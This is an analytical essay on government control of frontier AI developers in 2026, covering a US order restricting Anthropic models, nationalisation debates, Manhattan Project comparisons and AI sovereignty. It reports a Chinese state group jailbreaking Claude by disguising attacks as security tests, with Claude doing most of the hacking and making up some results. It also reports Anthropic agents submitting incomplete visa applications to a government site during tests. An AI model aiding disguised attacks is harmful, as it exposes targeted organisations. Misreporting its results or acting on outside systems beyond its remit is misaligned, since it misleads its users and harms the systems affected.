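The new Congress could write into law the process that Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want, with published standards for blocking a model. A bill would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or about 40 more votes in the House and 11 Republican votes in the Senate. Wiblin doubts that strong rules could get this much support. He expects more success with narrower measures, such as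 mandatory incident reports, and with provisions attached to bills that fund the government or the armed forces.

Committees can hold hearings without the president's signature. They could ask officials, under oath, the questions from the House members' June letter, and ask developers which models they are training and which test results they have not published. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will investigate AI companies' dealings with the administration. Such investigations could make both the companies and the administration more careful about private arrangements over access, even if Congress passes no law.

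### Stopping a model is easier than using it

The government could stop Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic's staff, money and offices are under American jurisdiction, and breaking export rules can be a crime. The model was also easier to stop because Anthropic ran it as an online service. If a company has published a model's weights, the government can stop further releases with a letter but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

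Officials depended on companies for almost everything else. Amazon's researchers discovered the jailbreak, and Anthropic's engineers built the remedy. The administration also relied on Anthropic after the company's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Clayton said the government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. This can work well, since the developer knows its model best, but it leaves officials reliant on a company they are supposed to be checking. CAISI gives them some independent knowledge, but it also needs the developer's staff and computing for its tests, which limits its independence.

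The order gave the government no new ability to use Mythos 5. To use a model for its own purposes, a government still needs a willing supplier or its own copy of the weights. Any federal agency that used Mythos 5 through Anthropic's ordinary service lost access on 12 June and had to wait for a place on Lutnick's list. Glasswing partners could not use the model to repair software for two weeks or more. Axios reported that allies' cyber capabilities suffered too.

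A long ban would also have damaged an industry that the administration wants to lead the world. Rozenshtein thought this gave the government its own reason to settle quickly. The government's power to block a release is therefore most useful for pressing a developer to make changes, and in June it helped official testers get earlier access. That access has some value beyond safety, because the first people to test a model that finds software flaws may also be the first to learn which programs are vulnerable.

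Anthropic still chooses most of the users. It opened a larger verification programme for security teams on 6 October, with three levels of access. In November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it had vetted through its own programmes.

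## Would competition with China lead the US government to take over AI development?

The Commerce Department's June order controlled who could use two finished models, while Anthropic kept training new ones as a private company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the government will soon want to control training too. He expects superintelligence to settle the rivalry between the United States and China. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He offers this mainly as a forecast. He generally opposes heavy government involvement in technology, but thinks the alternatives are worse in this case.

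### The argument from rivalry

Aschenbrenner expects official opinion to change suddenly, as it did over Covid. In early 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP. He thinks a similar shift will happen once AI can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or hack critical systems on its own. Officials would then regard superintelligence as a weapon and ask why companies were in charge of it.

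Security would be one reason for the government to step in. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could protect its model weights if stealing them became the top priority of China's intelligence service. Protecting them well would mean vetting researchers, monitoring them constantly, limiting their freedom to leave and guarding data centres against attack. He also objects to a chief executive commanding what he expects to be the world's most powerful weapon. And he worries that competing companies could not slow down. A single project could delay a training run by three months to investigate an alarming safety result, but a company that did this alone might fall behind.

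Competition with China makes this more urgent. In another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that China could catch up by building faster and stealing American research. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If China could not compete, American officials could rely on slower, ordinary regulation.

The government could also gain control without announcing a project. Officials might ask a laboratory to keep them informed about its progress, and mention export law if it hesitated. Few companies would want to fight the national security agencies in court, and officials could ask for more as the models improved. But if the government waits until similar models and enough chips have spread widely, taking over one company will not give it exclusive control.

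The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists four events that could push the US government towards a takeover:

- a model becomes dangerously capable in an area such as hacking or biology
- officials learn about a major advance too late, or cannot evaluate it themselves
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models
- China makes a breakthrough, or combines frontier models with its military in a threatening way

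Claude Mythos partly met the first condition in 2026, and the Pentagon's reliance on Claude partly met the third. The government responded by finding another supplier, restricting two models for 18 days and signing a voluntary accord. Aschenbrenner expected officials to become more involved as the stakes became visible, and they did, but they chose much milder measures than a takeover. They have not yet faced a Chinese breakthrough, and might choose differently after one.

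RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants received intelligence that China had started a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support. The participants emphasised finding out what was happening in both countries and creating a framework for working with companies. Even this scenario did not make a takeover the obvious response, though people in an exercise are under less pressure than a president in a crisis.

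### How the Manhattan Project used companies

Supporters of a government project often cite the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026).

The original Manhattan Project started slowly. In 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research. The government began a full-scale effort in December 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was possible, and the US Army took charge the next year. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and employed around 130,000 people at its peak.

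Companies did much of the work on the atomic bomb. DuPont, a chemical manufacturer, designed, built and ran the plant at Hanford in Washington State that made plutonium for it. The government owned the land, the reactors and the plutonium, and it paid DuPont's costs. A Senate inquiry in the 1930s had criticised DuPont for profiting from the First World War, so the company asked for a fee of only one dollar. It gave up patent rights from the work and left Hanford in 1946, when General Electric took over.

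This arrangement suited DuPont because work on the bomb was a temporary addition to its large chemical business. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to return to. If the government owned their models and kept the income, their investors would be left with little.

The Trump administration has compared a much smaller effort, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. Its order for the mission, a scientific programme launched in November 2025, calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission connects the computers and data of 17 national laboratories, but an article from the Alexander Hamilton Society points out that it has no mechanism for combining private companies' work on frontier AI. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post describes the government as an owner in the 1940s and a tenant in the Genesis Mission.

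### The monopoly after the war

Congress made the wartime arrangement permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Army's plants and laboratories. The commission owned all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and nearly every plant that could make it.

The law also banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. The government cancelled existing patents of this kind and compensated their owners. Information about making bombs or fissile material was secret from the moment someone worked it out, even if that person had never worked for the government. A similar law for AI could make a new training method secret as soon as a researcher at a private company discovered it.

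Congress later loosened the monopoly, allowing companies to own nuclear reactors under licence from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964. Weapons stayed with the state, though Aschenbrenner notes that companies still make parts for them but may never possess a finished one.

The Energy Department, which inherited much of this system, still hires companies and universities to run its laboratories. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) suggests using the same model for AI. The department has some of the world's fastest supercomputers and nearly 80 years' experience protecting nuclear secrets. It could also support several companies at once while protecting each one's intellectual property, so the companies could remain separate under this proposal.

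### Technologies the US government left to business

Electricity was as important to twentieth-century armies as any weapon, because factories needed it to make tanks and aircraft. Yet private companies supplied most American electricity, and the government regulated their prices and bought what it needed. Britain and France nationalised their electricity industries after the Second World War, but mainly to rebuild and reorganise their economies.

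Computing began with much more government involvement, but the government's role shrank as civilian demand grew. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and in 1962 the government bought essentially all the integrated circuits that American companies made. Within six years its share had fallen well below half because businesses had found so many uses for the circuits. The Defense Department also paid for the network that became the internet, but by 1995 companies were running the main American connections.

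The US government has sometimes taken over whole private networks during a war. It ran the railways from December 1917 to March 1920 and the telephone system for a year from August 1918, then returned both to their owners. Government control of a technology can therefore be temporary. But railways and telephone lines cannot leave the country, and their staff were doing familiar work, whereas the work of AI development changes every month.

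It is hard to control something people can copy, as the US government found with cryptography. In the early 1990s, it classified strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. But programmers had already shared the software online, and businesses wanted to use it to protect payments. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

### What made the bomb different

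*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history to suggest policies for AI. It concludes that the comparison can help people develop policy, although critics often object that the technologies are too different. Three of the differences help explain why the US government monopolised the bomb and not the other technologies.

| | Atomic bomb | Electricity | Computing and the internet | Frontier AI |
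|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for early growth | Government | Mostly private companies in the US | Government, then businesses | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian uses at that stage | Almost none | Many | Few at first, then many | Many |
| What a government could control | Fissile material | Power stations and lines | Early purchases, later very little | Advanced chips and large data centres |

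In the first two rows, frontier AI looks more like electricity than like the bomb. When the government took over the bomb project, it did not deprive millions of customers of a product or have to replace a large private investment.

The comparison with the bomb is stronger in the last row. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that for many of the steps in making AI chips, only one to three companies can do the work. Each type of sensitive nuclear equipment on an international control list, by contrast, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore control the supply of new chips more easily than that of some nuclear equipment. A frontier training run also needs a large data centre, which is difficult to hide.

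Chips are needed to make a model, much as factories are needed to make plutonium. But a thief can copy a model's weights, which is impossible with plutonium, and run them on chips already in use around the world. Belfield also assumes that better models will continue to need much more compute. He accepts that his proposals would be less useful if better algorithms, or training spread over many smaller sites, removed this need.

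The case for a government takeover also depends on whether AI is a finished weapon or an ingredient. Armies combine electricity with secret designs, so they can protect the designs without taking over the power stations. An army could similarly buy an ordinary AI model and add its own intelligence reports, targets and software, which would give the government little reason to own the developer. Mythos weakens this argument because it can find and exploit software flaws with little additional work. A system that could design weapons or improve itself would weaken it much further.

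### From customer to owner

The Cairo Review argues that the government is more likely to increase its control in stages than to seize a company suddenly. It predicts that developers will become more like defence contractors, with private owners, secure facilities for some models and government priority in a crisis. Aschenbrenner's forecast is closer to this than his Manhattan Project language suggests. He doesn't think researchers must become government employees, and he compares a possible joint venture to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing.

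| Form of control | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI services | Terms for its own use | Pentagon contracts |
| Reporting and security rules | Knowledge of new models, and better protection of weights | President Biden's 2023 order on powerful models |
| Control of release | A say over who uses a finished model | The June 2026 licence requirement |
| Priority in a crisis | First claim on a company's services | Orders under the Defense Production Act |
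| Part ownership | Income and sometimes votes | The government's stake in Intel |
| Public-private partnership | Shared control of sites, security and goals | Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture |
| Full ownership | Control of present and future models | The wartime plant at Hanford |

Biden's executive order required developers to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. Trump revoked it in January 2025, so government control does not always increase. But by late 2026 the government had used or threatened most of the measures short of full ownership.

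Aschenbrenner's forecast is easier to fulfil if his "government project" can mean a group of contractors, but it is then less informative about who holds power. His more specific predictions are easier to check. He expects leading laboratories to merge, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster to follow, all starting between late 2026 and 2028. In late 2026 the leading American developers were still separate companies, competing for customers and accusing each other of bad faith.

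A government can own shares in a company without controlling it. The Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate reported by Fortune. Some are "golden" shares, which typically let the holder veto certain decisions. In June 2026, Trump suggested a "partnership" that would give the public "pieces" of the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, according to the Cato Institute (2026).

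At the price Anthropic's shares sold for in November, half of the company would be worth about $750 billion. Even with that half, the government could lose an ordinary vote to the founders unless the law changed their special voting rights. But in June, the Commerce Department controlled access to Anthropic's best models without owning any of the company.

### The case for and against nationalisation

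Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, opposes full or partial government ownership of the AI industry. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that people discover which ideas work through competition. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical methods to support, and they would gain influence over a technology that people use to communicate. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply broadly.

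Thierer's argument is strongest against merging all the developers. In 2026 they overtook each other every few months, and customers could switch between them. The argument is weaker against a security rule that applied equally to every company, because such a rule would leave most of that competition in place. A government can also test competing ideas, as the Manhattan Project did when it paid for several ways of enriching uranium while also pursuing plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. This was expensive, and one general still decided what to fund.

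In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that if AI is as vital to national security as company leaders say, it is too important to leave under the control of a few billionaires. He calls this a question of sovereignty and wants the government to take the companies without paying for them. His concern is democracy at home, so his argument would apply even if China had no AI industry.

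Ackerman is right that company leaders cannot easily call their product a national weapon and also insist that the public should have no say over it. But nationalisation would give control first to the president and his officials, who might be no more willing to share it than company leaders are. In 2026 those officials included those who had tried to cut Anthropic off for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Achieving Ackerman's goal would therefore require new limits on the government as well as nationalisation.

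There are also legal obstacles. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to stop a strike from interrupting production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Defense Production Act originally allowed presidents to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, as Ackerman explains in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He hopes Congress will restore it, or that the government can use the rest of the Act to set very low prices.

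Congress could nationalise a developer, but the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Buying Anthropic at its November valuation would cost about $1.5 trillion, more than 40 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. The government would also take on the company's large commitments to its suppliers.

Financial failure would make a takeover much cheaper. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed in August 2026 that the government nationalise both companies if investors rejected them. General Motors is a more recent American precedent than Hanford. The government took a majority stake during the company's 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in 2013. Anthropic's successful share sale in November makes such a takeover less likely for now, but a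 fall in AI prices could make it plausible again.

### Would the work continue after a takeover?

A government that seized a developer would get its weights, data centres and written records, but not necessarily the people who know how to build the next model. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in March 2026 that nationalisation would give the lead to America's competitors, according to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). Private companies built the best models, and he thinks governments have a poor record with large, advanced software projects.

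Much of a laboratory's skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and never fully write down. A researcher may know from experience that a training run is about to fail, even if no manual describes the signs. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard lists this as one reason a laboratory is fragile under government coercion. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised Chinese laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even if the state gave it more computing power. American researchers would be at least as free to leave a nationalised laboratory.

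A government project would lose some staff to security rules even if nobody resigned. American developers employ many foreign nationals, and security clearances normally require US citizenship. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, depended heavily on scientists from abroad, including Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he started.

One possible answer is that AI will soon do most of the research. Aschenbrenner expects developers' staff to be "mostly automated" by the time superintelligence arrives, though he says this when explaining how a chief executive might carry out a coup. If AI could train its successor, a government with the model's weights and the data centres would have much less need to persuade researchers to stay.

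In 2026, people still supervised the research that Claude led at Anthropic. Timing is a serious problem for a government project. Aschenbrenner wants it to start a couple of years before rapid self-improvement, to leave time to secure the laboratories, but that is when staff matter most. If officials wait until researchers matter less, foreign spies may already have the model weights, and the company's own AI may be the only thing that understands how its successor works.

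Funding would also be an obstacle, because taxpayers would have to replace the income from customers if a government project kept its best models secret. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. He also doubts that anyone would build a $100 billion data centre to serve only a hundred government-approved companies.

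### One project or several?

Merging the leading developers would leave fewer copies of the most valuable weights to protect, and fewer people with access to them. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached level three of RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. Level three should stop criminal gangs but not the most capable states. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. It also warns that a national project would be hard to secure.

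Two past cases support that warning. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The US National Security Agency lost control of some of its hacking tools, and criminals and foreign governments used one of them in cyberattacks that disrupted hospitals and businesses in 2017. Government agencies may still protect weights better than companies do, but a spy inside a merged project could steal everything at once. The government could also give companies guards, intelligence and help with vetting without merging them, so security alone is a weak argument for a single project.

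Combining computing power could speed up research, but the benefit has limits. Suppose three equal developers merged and used all their computing for one model. They would have three times as much compute as each had before. Belfield thought that the largest training runs could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 2030. Spread over seven years, this is growth of about 3.7 times a year. At that rate, a threefold increase is worth about ten months of growth:

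ln(3) / ln(3.7) ≈ 0.84 years

This gain would come only once, and only if the companies can use each other's chips efficiently. It is also easy to lose, because the best Chinese models were only months behind in 2026. If moving staff, merging software and granting clearances stopped progress for six months, China could catch up before the new project had trained its first model.

A merged project could in principle use some of its lead to work on safety, since it would have no American competitor. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project continually check whether people will be able to control the systems it is building, and that it remain able to abandon rapid development if the evidence suggests they won't. Officials who had told Congress that the country had to beat China could find it difficult to change course. Several competing companies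 might move more recklessly, but their staff could compare findings, and a rival could expose a safety problem that one company wanted to hide.

The greatest danger of a single government project seems to be that it might put one president in control of AI in place of several powerful executives. Gibbons points out that the US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. She also uses the comparison to criticise the power of AI company heads.

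Aschenbrenner replies that courts, elections and an army trained to refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for centuries, while companies' special governance arrangements failed at their first test. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials. The Manhattan Project was so secret that even Vice President Truman did not know about the bomb until he became president. If a new project needed the same secrecy to keep out spies, Congress would find it harder to supervise.

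### A partnership with allies

Belfield proposes a project shared by the United States and its allies, in which companies and governments would carry out the largest training runs together in facilities with strict security. Participants would get access to the scarce chips they need. They would start with a pilot project, invest more if it worked, later bring in the remaining frontier projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries.

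He argues that this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project led by one company or country. An American president who wanted to use the system against political opponents, for example, might have to hide this from foreign partners. Allies could also contribute money, researchers and parts of the chip supply chain. But each additional government would bring more people to vet and another set of interests to satisfy.

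Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against each other, or against anyone else unless both consented. Aschenbrenner recommends a similar agreement for AI. But in 1946, the Atomic Energy Act stopped the United States from sharing most nuclear information, even with Britain, which had to develop its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Allies that joined an AI project today would want their own copies of the weights, or computers on their own territory, in case Congress cut off access again.

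### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman think that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, a problem they call the "Manhattan Trap". The usual reason for a government project is that the first country with superintelligence could dominate the others. If so, they argue, each country has the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described, and the project could start a war.

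The same belief discourages a country from spending time on safety, and a country that loses control of its system gains nothing from winning. If the country keeps control, a small group within its government may have enough power to ignore elections and courts. In the US, this could end the democracy that supporters of the project wanted to protect from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China would both be better off cooperating. They think each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, as in the coordination version of RAND's race game. Aschenbrenner disagrees because he thinks a country could break an agreement too quickly for others to respond. He would rather have the United States and its allies build a comfortable lead and use part of it to work on safety. His plan works only if China cannot steal the technology and does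 not attack the data centres.

If superintelligence would bring only a moderate advantage, the trap is less worrying, because a rival would have little reason to start a war over it, but there is also less reason for a Manhattan Project. Supporters of a government project need a reason that still holds after accounting for the rival's response. Protecting model weights is one such reason, because a country that cannot secure its models cannot reliably keep an agreement to limit their spread.

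A government that controlled its AI developers could slow them down as well as race. It could stop a dangerous training run or let foreign inspectors into a data centre without needing the owner's cooperation or a new law. Rivals might not believe that it had taken control to slow development, though, especially if the project was secret and its leaders spoke of dominance. The Cairo Review warns that China already has reason to see American laboratories as part of a national security project. It also reports that a dialogue about governing frontier models was under discussion at the May 2026 summit in Beijing, mainly because of Mythos.

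## Who holds the advantage in China and in countries without a frontier developer?

China's ruling Communist Party can certainly stop a Chinese developer, but it is much less clear how far it directs developers' research or how much its army gains from their models. Many people assume that the party would hold the advantage whichever company built the model, so a public fight like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon could not happen in China. Segal states this view strongly, writing that the party is "in command", sets long-term strategy and directs companies' energy toward the government's goals. He also counts the stability of this relationship among China's strengths. But he offers little evidence, and his claim combines several different powers.

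Most other governments have no frontier developer to command. They depend on models from the United States and China, and in June 2026 they learned how quickly they could lose access.

### How the party can control a developer

Over the past decade, China has pursued "military-civil fusion", a policy of quickly moving technologies with both civilian and military uses from companies and universities to the armed forces. Segal describes the plan as comprehensive, but this doesn't show that the armed forces have absorbed the technology.

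The government's control over releases is easier to establish. According to Compliance Week, in 2023 China published its rules for releasing models, while the US government put together its own within a month in 2026. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public generally has to register the service and pass a security assessment. These rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, so they give officials more control over products than over research.

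Officials can also influence companies from within. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate party branches, and government funds have invested heavily in AI firms. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops large AI models, and gained a board seat. The seat gives officials information and a voice, but it does not show that they make technical decisions.

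The government also appears to want to keep people and companies in China. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026, the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, complied with Chinese export rules.

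The party showed its power over a technology company most clearly in November 2020, when regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators shortly before. The US government can also act this quickly, as it did against Fable 5. The main difference is that a US company has more ways to fight back afterwards. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's demands, sued, and won in one of two courts, but a Chinese developer could hardly expect a court to overrule the party's leaders.

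### Open weights and foreign chips

Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open weights, which limits what the Communist Party gains from controlling the companies. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights that month. Once the weights are public, neither Moonshot nor the party can keep American companies and armed forces from using the model.

Official Chinese plans encourage open-source AI, and published models spread Chinese technology abroad. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds Alibaba's Qwen models in government-backed projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish their models. A company with few chips can't serve many foreign customers itself, and some customers would rather run a Chinese model on their own computers than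 send their data to China. Publication could therefore be a state policy that companies carry out, or a commercial choice that the state allows.

A Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos would help show whether the developer or the state holds the advantage in China. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario in which the developer Zhipu announces such a model and, as usual, publishes its weights within hours, before outsiders discover what it can do. The government might prevent this by requiring stricter tests before publication. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft paper from the University of Surrey, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn that China could restrict future models, for example after somebody used one to attack Chinese targets.

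The party also cannot use its authority over companies to get them more chips quickly. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips, and the US government decides which Nvidia chips China may buy. Beijing could move chips from one developer to another, but increasing the total is much harder. The most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The United States and its allies keep the best of these machines out of China.

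### What the Chinese military uses

Public evidence about the Chinese military's use of commercial models is limited. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. Tenders show what the military wants to buy, but not whether it uses the products or whether they work.

Experts interviewed for *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) expected China to be better at building existing AI into its weapons than at making breakthroughs. Nobody has published a good measure of whether this came true. They also thought China was unlikely to catch up with American breakthroughs, but its developers have since come within months of the frontier.

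A Chinese state-sponsored group also used an American model, Claude, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, according to Anthropic, which detected the campaign in September 2025. The hackers got Claude to help by passing off the attacks as defensive security tests. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as finding flaws and collecting passwords. A few of the break-ins succeeded, but some of Claude's results were made up, so the hackers had to check its work.

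Anthropic is the only source for most of this account. If Anthropic is right, the Chinese government's hackers found it useful to open accounts with an American developer, even though their government has authority over every Chinese one. Researchers linked to the Chinese military had earlier adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for military intelligence work. A military's use of an AI model is therefore poor evidence that its government controls the company that made the model.

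### Losing the best defences while attackers keep their tools

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from these two countries. A later edition of their source, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, says "virtually all" of the top models rather than all fifty, and its compute figure uses data from June 2025. These shares are approximate, but no other country has a comparable one.

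Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this concentration could leave defenders in other countries with weaker tools than their attackers. The United States or China can withdraw its best models from a hospital or power company abroad that uses them for defence. Attackers can keep using open-weight models with the safeguards removed, or misuse closed models through ordinary commercial accounts.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows how capable the open tools have become. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. K3's safeguards did not block the attempts.

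K3 did much worse at a harder task. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and it never succeeded in running code of its choice on the target. The best closed models, tested with their safeguards switched off, did so about 20 times on average. Attackers who rely on open models therefore also lack the best tools. The danger is greatest when an attacker has a frontier model and the defender does not.

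Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most successful attacks still exploit ordinary weaknesses, such as old software and default passwords. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model. They think a government with little money would almost certainly get more protection today by fixing ordinary weaknesses than by training a model. Their argument is more about the next few years, as attacks become cheaper and models improve.

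### What the June order did abroad

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with the June order, companies that used the models through large cloud services lost access at the same time, and some automated tasks stopped midway. But customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that new sessions moved to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or the user's usual model. Customers would have lost much more if they had relied on Fable 5 for a year or if the government had also banned the older models.

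The effects on foreign institutions varied. Herald Business reports that Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency had gained access to Mythos barely ten days earlier. EU institutions were still trying to get access, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*, so they lost only the prospect of using it. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that the British MP Al Carns said British companies had been testing the suspended model and hospitals had been piloting it. His claim is not an official count, and hospitals could not have done much with Fable 5 in three days.

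European politicians called for more independence. Gabriel Attal, the leader of President Macron's party, compared Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage that carries much of the world's oil. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative presidential candidate, wanted the state to buy more from French suppliers, according to Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*. The European Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips.

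These were mostly statements, and it is hard to tell how much new spending they produced. Governments had already launched 51 AI projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, by CNAS's count. That count ends in June, so it can't show a response to the order.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that some governments tried to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI at the G7 summit that month. When Mythos 5 returned, it was at first available only to approved American organisations, so a foreign government that needed it had more reason to seek approval than to wait for a European equivalent.

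### A model of AI sovereignty

AI sovereignty is the extent to which a country independently controls the AI it uses. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe what a country needs to achieve it and how a rival could interfere. Clancy works at the University of Maryland, and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects at three levels:

- The micro level is a single cabinet of AI servers, with its chips, electricity and cooling water.
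- The meso level is the data centre that houses the cabinets.
- The macro level is the whole country, including its total computing power, skilled workers and frontier models.

By their figures, a cabinet of 32 older Nvidia chips can do 128 quadrillion calculations a second. A country would need about 7,800 such cabinets, or 250,000 chips, to reach one zettaFLOPS, the unit they use to measure national computing power.

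As a country's AI industry grows, it runs short of some input, such as electricity. The country invests in new capacity, but this takes time to build, and growth stalls if the shortage lasts too long. Some inputs take longer to expand than others, so a country can have plenty of chips but not enough power to run them. Foreign models, data centres and workers can keep growth going for longer, but other governments may cut off access to them.

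A government can strengthen its own AI or weaken a rival's mainly through chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle think a rival could also use cyberattacks, disrupt supplies or stir up local opposition to new data centres.

Clancy and Naugle propose two measures of sovereignty. One divides the computing power a country controls by all the computing power it uses, and the other does the same for frontier models. These measures can be misleading on their own. A country that can use four frontier models, one of them its own, scores 25 percent. If a foreign government withdraws two of the others, the score rises to 50 percent although the country is worse off. Clancy and Naugle avoid part of this problem by measuring national power separately,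 as total computing power and the number of models available.

The model rests on three untested assumptions: that "agentic AI" (systems that pursue complex goals on their own) includes all earlier kinds of AI, that it will become an instrument of national power over which states compete, and that states may use diplomatic, economic or military means to control access to it. Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned their diagram of the model into a simulation, so it cannot show which leverage point matters most. The model also leaves out better training methods, which could let a country do more with the same chips, and does not distinguish a government from the companies on its territory.

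### Building a national model

A country without a frontier developer can train its own model, run published ones, control something the leading countries need, or rely on an ally.

| Option | What it secures | What can still go wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a national model | A model that no foreign government can withdraw | It is well behind the frontier and needs foreign chips | Millions of dollars for older abilities, over $1 billion for one frontier training run by 2027 |
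| Run open-weight models | Continued use of models already downloaded | Developers may stop publishing new ones | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control a bottleneck | Bargaining power | It supplies no model and works slowly | Usually decades of industrial investment |
| Rely on an ally | The best models while relations are good | The ally can withdraw them without notice | The supplier's price, plus political conditions |

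The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the Epoch AI data that Woodward and Rogoyski use. At that rate, it rises about 43-fold in three years. Better methods halve the computing needed for a fixed level of ability roughly every eight months, which cuts it to about a twenty-third over the same period. A determined government can therefore afford to match an older model, but keeping up with the frontier gets more expensive every year.

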